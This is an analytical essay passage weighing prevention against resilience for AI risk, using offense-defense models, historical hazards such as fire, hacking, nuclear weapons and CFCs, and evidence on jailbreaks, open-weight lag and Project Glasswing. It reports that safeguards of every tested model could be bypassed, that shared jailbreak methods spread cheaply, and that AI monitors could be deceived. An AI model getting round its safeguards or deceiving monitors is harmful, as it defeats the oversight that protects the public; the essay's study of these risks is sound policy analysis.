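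Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge leaving out interactions between layers. For example, travel restrictions during a pandemic slow the disease but may also slow the research that would make it less deadly. They do discuss "risk factors", events or conditions that weaken several layers without causing extinction themselves. Something similar happened in the deadliest accident in aviation history. A terrorist attack at one airport diverted traffic to another, where congestion kept planes from using separate routes for taxiing and take-off, and two planes collided on the runway. A smaller example is storing the plan for a power cut on a computer, which may not work during the power cut.

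### The race between diffusion and hardening

In the three-factor model, a defence counts the same whether it is ready today or in ten years. The adaptation buffer adds timing to the analysis. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Toner accepts that AI could soon help terrorists attack infrastructure or release new diseases. She rejects permanent nonproliferation as the remedy because, although training the very best model gets more expensive every year, matching a given level of ability quickly gets cheaper once somebody has reached it. Toner writes that often only a couple of years pass before a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can be done on a laptop with a good gaming chip.

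She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon kept shrinking. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually, they would have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

An invented example shows how this affects the difficulty of delaying access. Suppose that matching a dangerous capability costs $100 million at first, and that the cost falls by 90% each year. A group with $1 million can afford it after two years. Controls that multiply the group's cost by ten would delay it by one more year. A two-year delay would require controls that multiply the cost by a hundred.

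Toner wants society to use the time before a capability spreads as a buffer in which to harden its systems. If a capability takes 6 months to spread and society needs 18 months to harden its systems, it is exposed for 12 months. Society can lengthen the buffer by slowing the spread, or by forecasting the capability earlier so that work can begin before anyone demonstrates it. It can also harden its systems faster. The second column of this table, which uses invented numbers, shows how long attackers have before the last system is safe. The third assumes that organisations harden their systems at a steady pace, and gives the total exposure as an equivalent time with every system open.

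| Change | Time until the last system is safe | Equivalent time with every system open |
|---|---|---|
| None (spread 6 months, hardening 18) | 12 months | 4 months |
| Slow the spread by 6 months | 6 months | 1 month |
| Start 6 months earlier | 6 months | 1 month |
| Harden in 12 months instead of 18 | 6 months | 1.5 months |
| All three | None | None |

In the second column, a month of delay has the same effect as a month of faster hardening. In the third, delay helps slightly more, because it gives every system an extra 6 months, while faster hardening gives the full 6 months only to the last system. The third column matters for a gang that sends the same attack to every hospital in the country, since the attack will do less damage if most hospitals have updated. The second matters for someone looking for a single way into the power grid, who can get in as long as the slowest operator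 is still vulnerable.

Toner names several things that could make the strategy fail. A new technique may suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. Overhauling the security of critical infrastructure may be extremely hard. Several dangers may also arrive together. If a new dangerous capability appears every 12 months, each takes 6 months to spread, and the same overstretched teams need 18 months to prepare for each, they will finish the first job 12 months late, the second 18 and the third 24. Society would then have to expand its teams or slow the arrival of new capabilities, because a longer buffer for any one capability would only postpone the backlog.

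The length of the buffer also depends on the gap between closed and open-weight models, which researchers can measure. Nobody has comparable figures for the other number in the subtraction, which is how long a water company or a ministry of health takes to adapt.

Toner does not extend the argument to loss of control. She is "much less sanguine" that adaptation would help there, because people have long experience of new technologies giving bad actors stronger tools but none of machines more capable than themselves. Another reason for caution may be the model's assumption that the months before a capability spreads are safe because only a responsible developer has it. If the danger comes from the AI system rather than its users, those months may be the most dangerous. Toner is therefore more open to controls on the few huge computing clusters that train the most advanced models, such as limits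 on chip exports.

### When both sides spend more

Defenders can harden their systems faster by spending more, but attackers can spend more too. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked what happens when both sides increase their efforts together. In their simplest models, these increases help attackers at first and defenders later.

Their model of cyberattacks assumes that a system contains a fixed number of flaws, N, and that attackers and defenders each search at random. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has missed it. If the attacker finds A flaws and the defender finds D, the attacker can expect to end up with A × (N − D)/N usable ones. With an invented total of 100 flaws, the results are:

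| Flaws the attacker finds | Usable flaws, if the defender finds as many | Usable flaws, if the defender finds twice as many |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 25 | 19 | 12.5 |
| 50 | 25 | 0 |
| 75 | 19 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

The attacker does best when both sides search a moderate amount for flaws. When both search only a little, they rarely find the same flaws, so the attacker can use almost everything it finds, but it doesn't find much. The defender finds nearly every flaw when both search a lot, so few are left to exploit.

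Ground invasions follow the same pattern. Garfinkel and Dafoe imagine a front with ten points, where an attacker needs twice the defender's strength to break through and at most one unit of troops fits at any point. If each side has two units, the defender has to spread them over all ten points, with 0.2 units at each, while the attacker concentrates its troops at two points and gets 1.2 units through. If each side has five units, no attacking troops get through.

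According to Garfinkel and Dafoe, the pattern appears when four conditions all hold: a fully defended point stops the attack there, the defender can eventually cover every point, lower spending leaves gaps, and the attack as a whole succeeds only if it succeeds somewhere. Missile defence probably fails the second condition, because interceptors get in each other's way. If each interceptor stops its target 80% of the time and the defender fires one at every incoming missile, 2 out of 10 missiles get through, but so do 200 out of 1,000, so growth keeps helping the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogen attacks and the deception of employees to later work, and it is not obvious that defenders could ever cover every point against either.

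Even for software, the model leaves out two things that matter in 2026. It treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, but attackers can learn about the flaw from a published fix and exploit it until users install the fix. It also assumes that nobody adds new flaws. If programmers add 30 flaws each month and defenders remove 30% of the existing ones, the number of flaws settles at 100. If AI doubles both rates, the number still settles at 100. AI helps defenders only if it speeds up repairs more than it speeds up the writing of faulty code. The record numbers of patches do not show that software has passed the attackers' peak, because nobody knows how many flaws remain.

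Similarity between AI tools helps the defender here, although it harms layered defences. If both sides use tools that find the same flaws, the attacker finds few that the defender has missed. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected that automation might increase this overlap, but concluded that its short-term effect was ambiguous. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, later wrote that in cybersecurity, defenders who keep up with new flaws and tactics could gain more from AI than attackers, but called that advantage "far from guaranteed". *Tipping the Scales* (2025) adds that the balance differs from tool to tool, and that decisions about research and deployment can change it.

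All of this assumes that attackers and defenders grow at similar rates. The engineer Eric Drexler objects to that assumption in *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*. He finds the idea of "defense-dominant technologies" misleading because it assumes that both sides deploy at roughly the same scale, and he expects AI to make enormous differences in scale possible. In the model of software flaws, a defender who always searches ten times as hard as the attacker cuts the attacker's best result from 25 usable flaws to 2.5. Defenders with enough resources can also overcome a cost disadvantage, as in Barak's comparison of computing resources. If it costs $5 to defend against every $1 of attack, they have to spend at least five times as much as the attackers.

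Outspending an attacker five to one works against terrorists, who are poor compared with states. Two equal powers cannot outspend each other, so both could be safe only if each kept its offensive forces below a fifth of the other's defences and could prove it. Drexler's proposal includes such a limit, because he wants states to deploy defensive systems together and verify that nobody is building offensive ones. A verified limit on weapons is a form of prevention, so the resilience he promises depends on prevention.

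Drexler's *Coercive Cooperation* explains why rival states might agree to cooperate. It assigns each side a value of 95 for mutual security, 100 for victory and −100 for defeat. A state certain of victory would gain 5 points by trying to dominate a cooperative rival, but if the attempt had more than a 2.5% chance of ending in defeat, cooperation would be worth more. The result depends on these illustrative values, which Drexler concedes may understate the joy of crushing an enemy. He lists ignorance of the option, institutional inertia and distrust as the main obstacles. He also claims that "properly positioned" AI resources can thwart anything, for example by monitoring gene synthesis everywhere, and acknowledges that intervention on this scale immediately suggests a dystopia.

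Defences can also change what an enemy decides to do. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* argues that technologies have no fixed balance and that some defences are destabilising. A shield against ballistic missiles is the standard example, because a rival that fears losing its deterrent may act before the shield is finished. A comment on *A theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance* suggests that rivals stay in balance only while the offense-defense balance shifts slowly enough for them to adapt. If AI moved the world quickly through the middle of the table, the defenders' eventual advantage might come too late.

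### The doomed climber

In the models so far, a safety measure is at worst a waste of money. The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, argue that it can do harm. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground she asks for chalk, which will help her to climb higher but will not stop her from falling. Without the chalk she will break a few bones. With it she will probably die, so a decent onlooker should refuse. They present the parallel with AI as a puzzle, an apparently sound argument for a conclusion that hardly anyone believes. It has four premises:

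1. AI will fail at some point. A failure is an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the world can expect to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power that AI can be expected to reach before it first fails.
4. People should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI failure in the first year would kill 10,000 people and that the toll doubles with every year of progress. If safety measures delay the failure from the second year to the sixth, the toll rises from 20,000 deaths to 320,000.

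Cappelen and colleagues defend the first premise with three observations. Safety always depends on fallible bottlenecks, such as the people who write the rules and the switches that cut the power. It also faces what they call a perfection barrier: hitting a bullseye that takes up a tenth of the target can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the target, whereas a powerful system can do enormous damage without aiming. Finally, if AI strengthens both safety and danger, the balance between them will fluctuate, and even a brief lapse will do more damage as both grow more powerful.

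These are good reasons to doubt that safety will ever be perfect, but how close failure is to certain depends on the length of the period. If human error alone causes a 1% chance of failure each year, the chance of at least one failure is 18% over 20 years and 63% over a century. The argument can still hold if failure is not quite certain. In the example, measures that postponed failure from the second year to the sixth would reduce the expected number of deaths only if they had a better than 94% chance of preventing failure altogether.

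The second premise is weaker, because it concerns only the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues discuss this objection themselves, using the example of a terrorist who plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city. If the village is saved, the first successful attack will be a bigger one, but saving it is obviously right if the other attacks will happen anyway. They reply that the future of AI is not fixed like the terrorist's plan, and that the loss of the village might prompt the town to protect itself.

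So the outcome depends heavily on what people do after an early disaster. In the example, suppose that AI without safety measures would fail every year from the second to the sixth. If the first failure leads people to stop, 20,000 die. If it does not, 620,000 die, compared with 320,000 in the single late failure. Leaving out the safety measures then saves lives on average only if the first disaster has a better than even chance of making people stop. Postponing a failure may also no longer make it worse once AI is powerful enough to kill everyone, although Cappelen and colleagues point out that some fates are worse than extinction.

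Whether the third premise holds depends on the safety measure. Training that makes a model pleasant and reliable enough to sell is very like the climber's chalk, because it helps developers move on to stronger models. Nielsen's complaint about market-supplied safety is a milder version of the same argument. A ban on more powerful systems has the opposite effect, and Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences of their argument. Their argument therefore counts against safeguards that clear the way for stronger models, and in favour of prevention that limits how strong models become.

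The fourth premise is less harmless than it looks, though Cappelen and colleagues think rejecting it would be a desperate way to escape the argument. Anyone who left out a safeguard to bring on an early failure would be accepting the deaths of at least 10,000 people because of a forecast. Even someone who judges actions by their expected results would first need to be very sure of the other three premises.

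### Softening the fall

Supporters of resilience will want a way to limit the harm when prevention fails. Cappelen and colleagues accept ordinary mitigation, such as developing an antiviral drug against a known virus, but doubt that it would help much against the worst failures. They argue that the people and institutions that repair damage are as fallible as those that try to prevent it, and that repair needs even more precision than prevention. Smoothing out the ripples from a stone thrown into a pond, for example, would take far finer control than throwing the stone. Some damage, such as death, can't be repaired at all.

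Cappelen and colleagues add that mitigation may affect when failures happen. If it delays them, the failures will be larger. Making their timing less predictable can also increase expected deaths. In the running example, a failure that is certain to come in the fourth year kills 80,000 people. If it is equally likely to come in the second year or the sixth, the average date is the same, but the expected number of deaths is 170,000, because the late failure is so much worse than the early one. The arithmetic is right, but they offer little evidence that mitigation makes the timing of failures less predictable, and some mitigations, such as a hospital's backup generator, have no obvious effect on when an AI system fails.

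They concede that climbing "could be a great idea" if the rock face has handles fixed to it. The climber is then less likely to fall, and if she does, she can grab a handle to slow herself down. She may climb higher than before and still come to less harm, so the height of the fall no longer determines how bad it is.

Software with machine-checked proofs is a handle of this kind. It closes off some routes by which an AI system could do harm and limits how far the damage spreads if the system finds another. In the running example, the damage that AI can do grows 16-fold between the second year and the sixth. Handles that postpone the failure by those four years must therefore remove more than 94% of the damage to leave the climber better off. A measure that reduces the damage without postponing the failure helps even if it removes much less, unless people feel so well protected that they build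 more powerful AI sooner.

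## How societies handled earlier dangerous technologies

The climber's handles have real counterparts. Over the past 150 years, people have rebuilt cities to resist fire, learned to repair networked computers, locked up bomb-grade uranium and stopped making a family of useful chemicals. These efforts provide real data rather than numbers from a simple model, although none of the four hazards closely resembles AI.

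### Fire

In February 1904 a fire that began in a Baltimore basement burned for more than 30 hours and destroyed over 1,500 buildings. Firefighters who came by train from Washington found that their hoses did not fit Baltimore's hydrants. Rhodes (2015), in *Conflagration in Baltimore*, describes how American cities stopped having fires like this. Until then, insurers rarely lowered premiums for owners who built with fire-resistant materials, and a few sound buildings could not protect a district full of firetraps. The insurers' national board published a model building code in 1905. The Baltimore fire and the San Francisco earthquake and fire of 1906 made cities more willing to adopt such rules. Insurers then began to lower premiums for owners who removed hazards and for cities that passed codes. Safer wiring and better fire services also helped.

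Insurers had become harder to ruin. An 1835 fire in the business district of New York bankrupted almost all of the 26 insurers there, because they had insured only local buildings. By 1904 insurers had spread their risks across the country and built up reserves. They paid almost 90% of the claims from that year's fire in Baltimore, and the city recovered quickly.

This protection is expensive. Nielsen's figure of more than $300 billion a year matches the total in University at Buffalo's *The total cost of structural fires in the United States is…* (2017), which was $328.5 billion for 2014, or 1.9% of GDP. But that total includes $55.4 billion of losses from the fires themselves. The other $273.1 billion went to fire protection, fire departments, insurance and similar costs, or about five dollars for every dollar lost. As the economy grew, the cost of fire fell by roughly a third as a share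 of GDP between 1980 and 2010, according to State of Connecticut's *NFPA Reports Total Cost of Fire Up 38 Percent from 1980*.

According to Schaenman and Sondik's *Downward Trend in U.S. Fire Death Rate Has Reversed*, US fire deaths also fell from about 7,400 in 1977 to 3,005 in 2011, or from 3.4 to 1.0 per 100,000 people. They credit smoke alarms, sprinklers, public education, safer products and a decline in smoking. Nobody fully understands why deaths have risen since, to 3,920 in 2024.

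It is hard to say how much of the fall in US fire deaths came from preventing fires and how much from surviving them. NIST's *Protection From Fire Risks* (2026) reports that the share of homes with a smoke alarm rose from 10% in 1975 to at least 92% by 2000, while deaths roughly halved. Yet the National Safety Council's *Fire-related Fatalities and Injuries* shows that deaths per 1,000 reported home fires rose from 7.1 in 1980 to 8.9 in 2024. On those figures, deaths fell because fire departments heard of fewer fires, even though a reported fire is now more likely to kill. Alarms may explain part of this, because someone who wakes in time to put out a burning pan never calls the fire department, which leaves the worse fires to be reported.

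Making the source of ignition safer has also saved lives, which Nielsen's comparison leaves out. Since 1994, US rules have required disposable lighters to be difficult for children under five to use. At least 85% of the small children on a test panel must fail to work one. *Study of the effectiveness of the US safety standard* (Smith, Greene and Singh, 2002) used older children as a comparison group, because the rule was not meant to affect them. Relative to that group, fires started by under-fives fell by 58%, and the rule prevented an estimated 100 deaths in 1998 alone. The evidence is weaker for cigarettes that go out when nobody is smoking them. *Association between fire-safe cigarette legislation and residential fire deaths* (Yau and Marshall, 2014) found a 19% lower rate of home fire deaths after states required them, but people were also smoking less and buying more alarms. The lighter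 standard works well despite being far from a guarantee because small children don't share ways to defeat it, whereas people publish instructions for defeating the safeguards on AI models.

City fires have since come back. "It's like watching polio return," the fire historian Stephen Pyne says in Firehouse's *Fire Experts Discuss Inconvenient Truths about CA Wildfires*. In January 2025, fires destroyed more than 16,000 structures in and around Los Angeles, with insured losses estimated at $40 billion. Many of the buildings were older than the 2008 codes for fire-prone districts, according to Natural Hazards Research Australia's *Los Angeles fires 12 months on*. The wildfire researcher Jack Cohen had spent three days in Pacific Palisades, one of the places that burned, teaching firefighters and owners how to protect homes, but they did not fully follow his advice. Old software poses the same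 problem as old houses, since a better standard does not protect a hospital system installed before the standard existed.

Fires resemble AI misuse in that almost anyone can start one, and the damage depends heavily on the neighbours' precautions. But fire is a poor guide to how fast a society can adapt. Chicago burned in 1871, the model code came 34 years later, and it took until 1950 for almost all states to accept the insurers' system for pricing risk. Cities had many fires to learn from in that time, and no fire could spread to every city at once.

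### Computer security

Computer worms are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. In 1988 a graduate student named Robert Morris released one that disabled thousands of computers, perhaps a tenth of those on the internet at the time. In January 2003 the Slammer worm infected most vulnerable machines in about ten minutes. That was too fast for anyone to organise a response, so only precautions taken beforehand could help. Microsoft had published a fix six months earlier, but many owners had not installed it. Later in 2003 the company began releasing fixes on a monthly schedule, and in 2004 it switched on the Windows firewall by default.

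People also worried about tools that find security flaws. In 1995 Dan Farmer, a security engineer, released a free network scanner called SATAN on the internet. The Independent reported at the time that one industry newspaper compared this to "mailing assault rifles to 5,000 random homes". The predicted disaster didn't happen, but security didn't improve much either. According to Pessimists Archive's *Before MYTHOS, SATAN*, Farmer used the scanner to audit thousands of websites in 1996 and found flaws that their owners had left unpatched.

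Finding software flaws has kept getting easier relative to fixing them. Anyone can download a fuzzer, an automated testing tool, and one project that uses fuzzers, OSS-Fuzz, has reported tens of thousands of bugs since 2016. But each report makes more work for the software's maintainers, as Kilian and Ingram (2026) acknowledge in *From Finding to Fixing*. Bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws, have been a cheap way to find them. The US Defense Department's first bounty program, in 2016, produced 138 valid reports for about $150,000, and the defense secretary estimated that hiring a firm for the same job would have cost more than $1 million.

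The US government's attempt to keep strong encryption scarce did lasting damage. In the 1990s companies could generally export encryption software only in a weakened form, for example with 40-bit keys. A computer that tries a billion keys a second can test every 40-bit key in less than 20 minutes. The government lifted most of the limits in 2000, but many web servers went on supporting the weakened versions. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick browsers into using them, so Americans' own connections were still at risk.

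Secrecy failed in a different way with EternalBlue, a tool the US National Security Agency (NSA) developed to break into Windows computers. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017, a month after Microsoft issued a fix. In June, Russian military intelligence used it in NotPetya, an attack on Ukraine that entered companies through Ukrainian tax software. Fortune (2018) reported that Russia denied responsibility and pointed out that Russian computers were infected too.

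The fix was not enough because NotPetya could enter a network through one unpatched machine, collect administrators' passwords from memory, and use them to log in to machines that did have the fix (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020, *Pirates without Borders*). It displayed a ransom demand, but paying was useless because the attackers had kept no means of unlocking the files. The table gives the losses of four of the companies it hit.

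| Company | Reported cost | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Merck (medicines) | $670 million | Could not fill orders for some products, including vaccines |
| FedEx (delivery) | $400 million | Its European business still did some work by hand six weeks later |
| Maersk (shipping) | $300 million | Reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days |
| WPP (advertising) | $15 million | Kept the damage down because its systems were not fully integrated |

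Maersk's chairman said that rebuilding after NotPetya would normally have taken about six months, according to SC Magazine. During the rebuilding, staff ran operations by hand, and the company handled only about 20% less freight than usual. Maersk was also lucky that it didn't lose every copy of the directory that controls access to its network. It kept about 150 copies as backups for each other, but NotPetya wiped nearly all of them at once. The journalist Andy Greenberg later reported that a single copy survived, in Ghana, because a power cut had taken it offline.

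Most of the damage fell on companies that NotPetya never infected. Crosignani and colleagues estimate that customers of the affected firms lost $7.3 billion, about four times the firms' own losses, and that customers with few alternative suppliers suffered most. These customers drew on cash reserves and bank credit, which let them maintain investment and employment, and many later found additional suppliers. Auto Remarketing's *3 suggestions for handling cybercrime from 3 New York Fed economists* puts the total damage at about $10 billion.

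Attacks like this strengthened the case for assuming that intruders will get in. Under an approach called zero trust, a computer gains no privileges from being inside the company's network. The network checks each request separately, and barriers between its sections limit how far an intruder can go. In 2022 the White House told federal agencies to meet zero-trust goals by the end of September 2024.

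Of the four cases, this one is closest to AI misuse, because the attackers adapt and many AI-assisted attacks will hit the same computers. Recovery from NotPetya depended on things the attack did not reach, such as working banks, rival suppliers and employees who could manage with paper. Recovery would be much harder for a society that relied on similar AI systems for all of these. The theft of EternalBlue is also a warning against relying on secrecy to contain a dangerous model, since one of the world's best-funded security agencies lost control of its own tool.

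### Nuclear weapons

Knowledge of how to build a nuclear bomb proved hard to contain as well. In the 1960s a US weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design one from published sources. They produced a credible design in about three years, but they did not have the material to build it. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is the type that sustains an explosion, while weapons normally use uranium enriched to about 90%. Enrichment takes special equipment and a lot of work, which gives inspectors something to look for.

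The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, relies on this bottleneck. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. The treaty is not the only reason, because some countries went without nuclear weapons after an ally promised to protect them. The controls also failed at times. India's first test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Nonproliferation has taken decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, as Kapoor and Narayanan point out in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

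AI chips are the closest equivalent to enriched uranium. A trained model is quite different because thieves who steal one can make as many copies as they like, whereas enough stolen uranium for one bomb makes only one bomb. A control system that loses a single copy of a dangerous model may therefore have failed completely, even though one that loses track of a small amount of uranium may still be working well.

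Governments also considered how to survive a nuclear war. Shelters can protect people against fallout because its radiation fades quickly. As a rule of thumb, the dose rate drops tenfold for every sevenfold increase in time since the explosion, so it falls to about a hundredth of its one-hour level after two days and about a thousandth after two weeks. Two weeks in a good basement would therefore spare people most of the dose. Shelters would do little for people close to the explosion, and survivors would still face the loss of burned crops, hospitals and power stations.

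The strategist Herman Kahn argued in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) that preparing to survive a nuclear war was worthwhile because some outcomes were much worse than others. He estimated that the US economy would need 10 years to recover from a war that killed 20 million people, and 50 years if it killed 80 million. Critics replied that shelters might make leaders more willing to risk a war, and that an enemy could add warheads. Switzerland built shelter places for its whole population, while the United States never came close. Nobody knows which country judged better, because no nuclear war has happened.

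In 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down missiles before they arrived. Paul Nitze, his adviser on arms control, set two conditions in a speech in February 1985. The defence had to survive an attack on itself, because otherwise the enemy would have a reason to strike it first. Expanding the defence also had to cost less than adding enough offence to beat it. Suppose an enemy can add a decoy for $1 million and the defender, unable to tell it from a warhead, has to fire a $10 million interceptor at it. A hundred decoys would then cost the enemy $100 million and the defender $1 billion, so the enemy would keep adding them. Decoys are a serious problem in space, where a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead because there is no air to slow it.

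The United States spent about $30 billion on the Strategic Defense Initiative in its first decade and never deployed the missile shield. The Clinton administration ended the programme in 1993 and turned to more limited missile defences. The timing may have made the task harder. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) notes that a technology's danger depends partly on the order of inventions, for instance on whether a working missile shield comes before or after several countries have large numbers of long-range missiles.

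Nitze's test is useful for any defence against an opponent who can respond, including defences against AI-assisted attacks.

| Defence | Does it survive an attack on itself? | Is it cheaper to extend than to beat? |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof that a library has no memory errors | Yes, because there is nothing to disable | Yes for those errors, though attackers can look for another way in |
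| Finding and patching flaws with AI | Partly, because attackers can learn from each patch | Unclear |
| AI systems that monitor other AI systems | Only if the attacker cannot corrupt or deceive them | Unknown, and shared flaws could make them cheap to beat |

The prices given earlier for a Linux patch and a working attack on Firefox are similar, but they come from different projects and leave out the cost of getting users to install patches, which is often the hard part. However, one patch can protect millions of machines.

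### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Ozone depletion is a clear case of a hazard that people had to stop at the source. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam because the chemicals were cheap, stable and nontoxic. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere, break apart and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that screens out ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs, and they tightened it several times as the evidence grew.

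Newspapers reported in 1987 that the US interior secretary, Donald Hodel, had suggested adapting to ozone loss with hats, sunglasses and sunscreen as an alternative to a treaty on CFCs, although Hodel said the reports misrepresented him. These measures would not have protected crops or plankton. A NASA-led simulation in 2009 found that if CFC production had kept growing, two-thirds of the ozone layer would have been gone by 2065, and people in a city like Washington would have sunburned in about five minutes. Because CFCs stay in the air for decades, waiting until adaptation had visibly failed would have meant many more years of damage.

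The Montreal Protocol has ended nearly 99% of the production and use of the chemicals it controls. Rich countries have paid more than $4 billion into a fund that helps poorer ones switch to substitutes. A United Nations assessment in 2023 expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica.

Phasing out CFCs was easier than controlling AI would be, for several reasons. A small number of companies made most of the CFCs, and they could sell substitutes instead. Customers did not care which gas was in their refrigerators, whereas people who want a more capable AI system usually want the same capability that makes it dangerous. The treaty could also survive some cheating. In 2018, scientists who monitor the air found that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. They traced much of the increase to eastern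 China, and emissions then fell again. The illegal production delayed the recovery only slightly, because the damage was proportional to the amount produced. Violations of an AI treaty might have to be detected in less than the six years this one took.

### Learning from hazards that people survived

These cases are a selected group, because no one would be left to study a technology that had killed everyone. A long record without disaster is also weak evidence that a technology is safe. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% every year since 1945, the world would still have had a 44% chance of avoiding one for the following 81 years. Counting only wars also leaves out near misses. Nielsen names Vasili Arkhipov and Stanislav Petrov, who on separate occasions each stopped what could have become a full nuclear exchange.

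Nielsen also contrasts two predictions by weapons scientists. In 1946 they correctly calculated that a thermonuclear explosion would not set the atmosphere on fire. In 1954 they expected a test at Bikini Atoll to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because a form of lithium they had thought inert took part in the reaction. People could study and correct the mistake about the yield, but a mistake about the atmosphere would have left no one alive to correct it.

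Selection matters less for fire and hacking, where failures are common and recorded. But these hazards may be too simple to be a good guide to AI. Fire does not plan, and hackers usually want money or political advantage, which they can get only if society keeps working. None of the four cases includes an opponent more capable than the defenders.

With that caution, the cases do suggest which features of a hazard favour which approach.

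| Feature of the hazard | Which approach it helped | How far AI shares it |
|---|---|---|
| It needs a scarce material | Prevention (enriched uranium) | Partly for training, much less for running a finished model |
| There is a good substitute | Prevention (CFCs) | For some uses, such as specialised models without the dangerous ability |
| A small violation does little harm | Prevention (CFCs) | Not if someone can copy a leaked model |
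| Almost anyone can cause it | Resilience (fire, hacking) | Yes, for misuse of open-weight models |
| Failures are frequent and limited | Resilience (fire, hacking) | For fraud and ordinary hacking, but not for loss of control |
| The opponent can respond cheaply | Neither fully (missile defence) | Yes, for both human attackers and hostile AI systems |

Most of the successes combined prevention with resilience. Fire safety includes child-resistant lighters as well as fire engines, and police arrest hackers while engineers repair the software. Even when almost anyone could get the means to do harm, governments sometimes did more than protect likely targets. Kapoor and Narayanan mention that terrorist attacks after the invention of dynamite led to more surveillance by the FBI.

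But the balance differed with the stakes. Societies relied mostly on resilience where they could repair the damage, as with fires and hacking, and mostly on prevention where they could not, as with nuclear war and the loss of the ozone layer. A supporter of prevention would expect this pattern, but it offers less encouragement about AI because nonproliferation had a scarce material to control and the Montreal Protocol regulated a small industry that had substitutes to sell. A dangerous AI model that anyone could copy would carry stakes as high as the worst of these cases and be harder to prevent than any of them.

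## What AI safeguards and incidents have shown since 2025

Tests of real models and the incidents of 2026 are more direct evidence of how hard a dangerous AI model would be to control. Comparisons with uranium and CFCs give only a rough idea.

### Safeguards last longer, but all of them have gaps

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested leading models since November 2023. Its staff look for "universal jailbreaks", general methods of getting a model to answer requests it is supposed to refuse. Computer Weekly reported that the time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. But every system they tested could still be bypassed in some way, and protection varied between companies, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (December 2025).

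A safeguard that takes an expert several hours to break will stop most people who ask a chatbot for help with a crime. It won't stop a group with one skilled member, and once that member shares the method, nobody else has to repeat the work. If 1,000 people use a method that took six hours to find, the work averages about 22 seconds each. The developer of a closed model can at least block a method after learning about it. The AI Security Institute found dozens of weaknesses in joint tests of biological safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic, and its work with developers has led to fixes.

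Models also became more dangerous while their safeguards improved. By late 2025 they could complete half of the apprentice-level hacking tasks in the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, up from just over 10% in early 2024. In April 2026 Anthropic held back its model Claude Mythos Preview. The next month it wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to release a model that good at hacking.

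Developers can also keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, but its predecessor had scored only 33%, so the filter cancelled about a sixth of the improvement between the two models. The effect was probably limited because a model that reads and writes code well already knows much of what hacking requires. Users can also restore the missing knowledge with further training, as with Evo 2.

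### Four months, or perhaps ten

The adaptation buffer depends on how soon people can download models with capabilities that only a few companies had before. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in 2026 that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January. Its earlier estimate was three months. AISI put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

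Estimates of how far open models lag depend a good deal on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4–6 months on those with public questions, but 8–10 months on those with private ones. Developers can train a model for a public test, on purpose or by accident, so the longer figure may be closer to the truth. The lag may also be longer for hacking than for general ability. Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, was well behind the leading US systems at exploiting software flaws.

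Releasing a closed model may shorten the buffer. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. If he is right, selling access to a model can help rivals catch up even if nobody steals the weights.

Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on one independent index on 3 December, as Raschka noted in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). Its developer had chosen to weaken the model's hacking skills.

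Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones suggested that an open-weight model of similar general ability would follow between early August and early November. Defenders' progress by then is a fair test of whether the delay was long enough.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic used the time for Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source groups access to Mythos so they can fix their software before attackers have anything similar. After a month, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

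Progress has been much slower on open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count, shown below as of 2 November.

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| AI models found a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms checked it | 6,376 |
| The firms confirmed that it was real | 6,009 |
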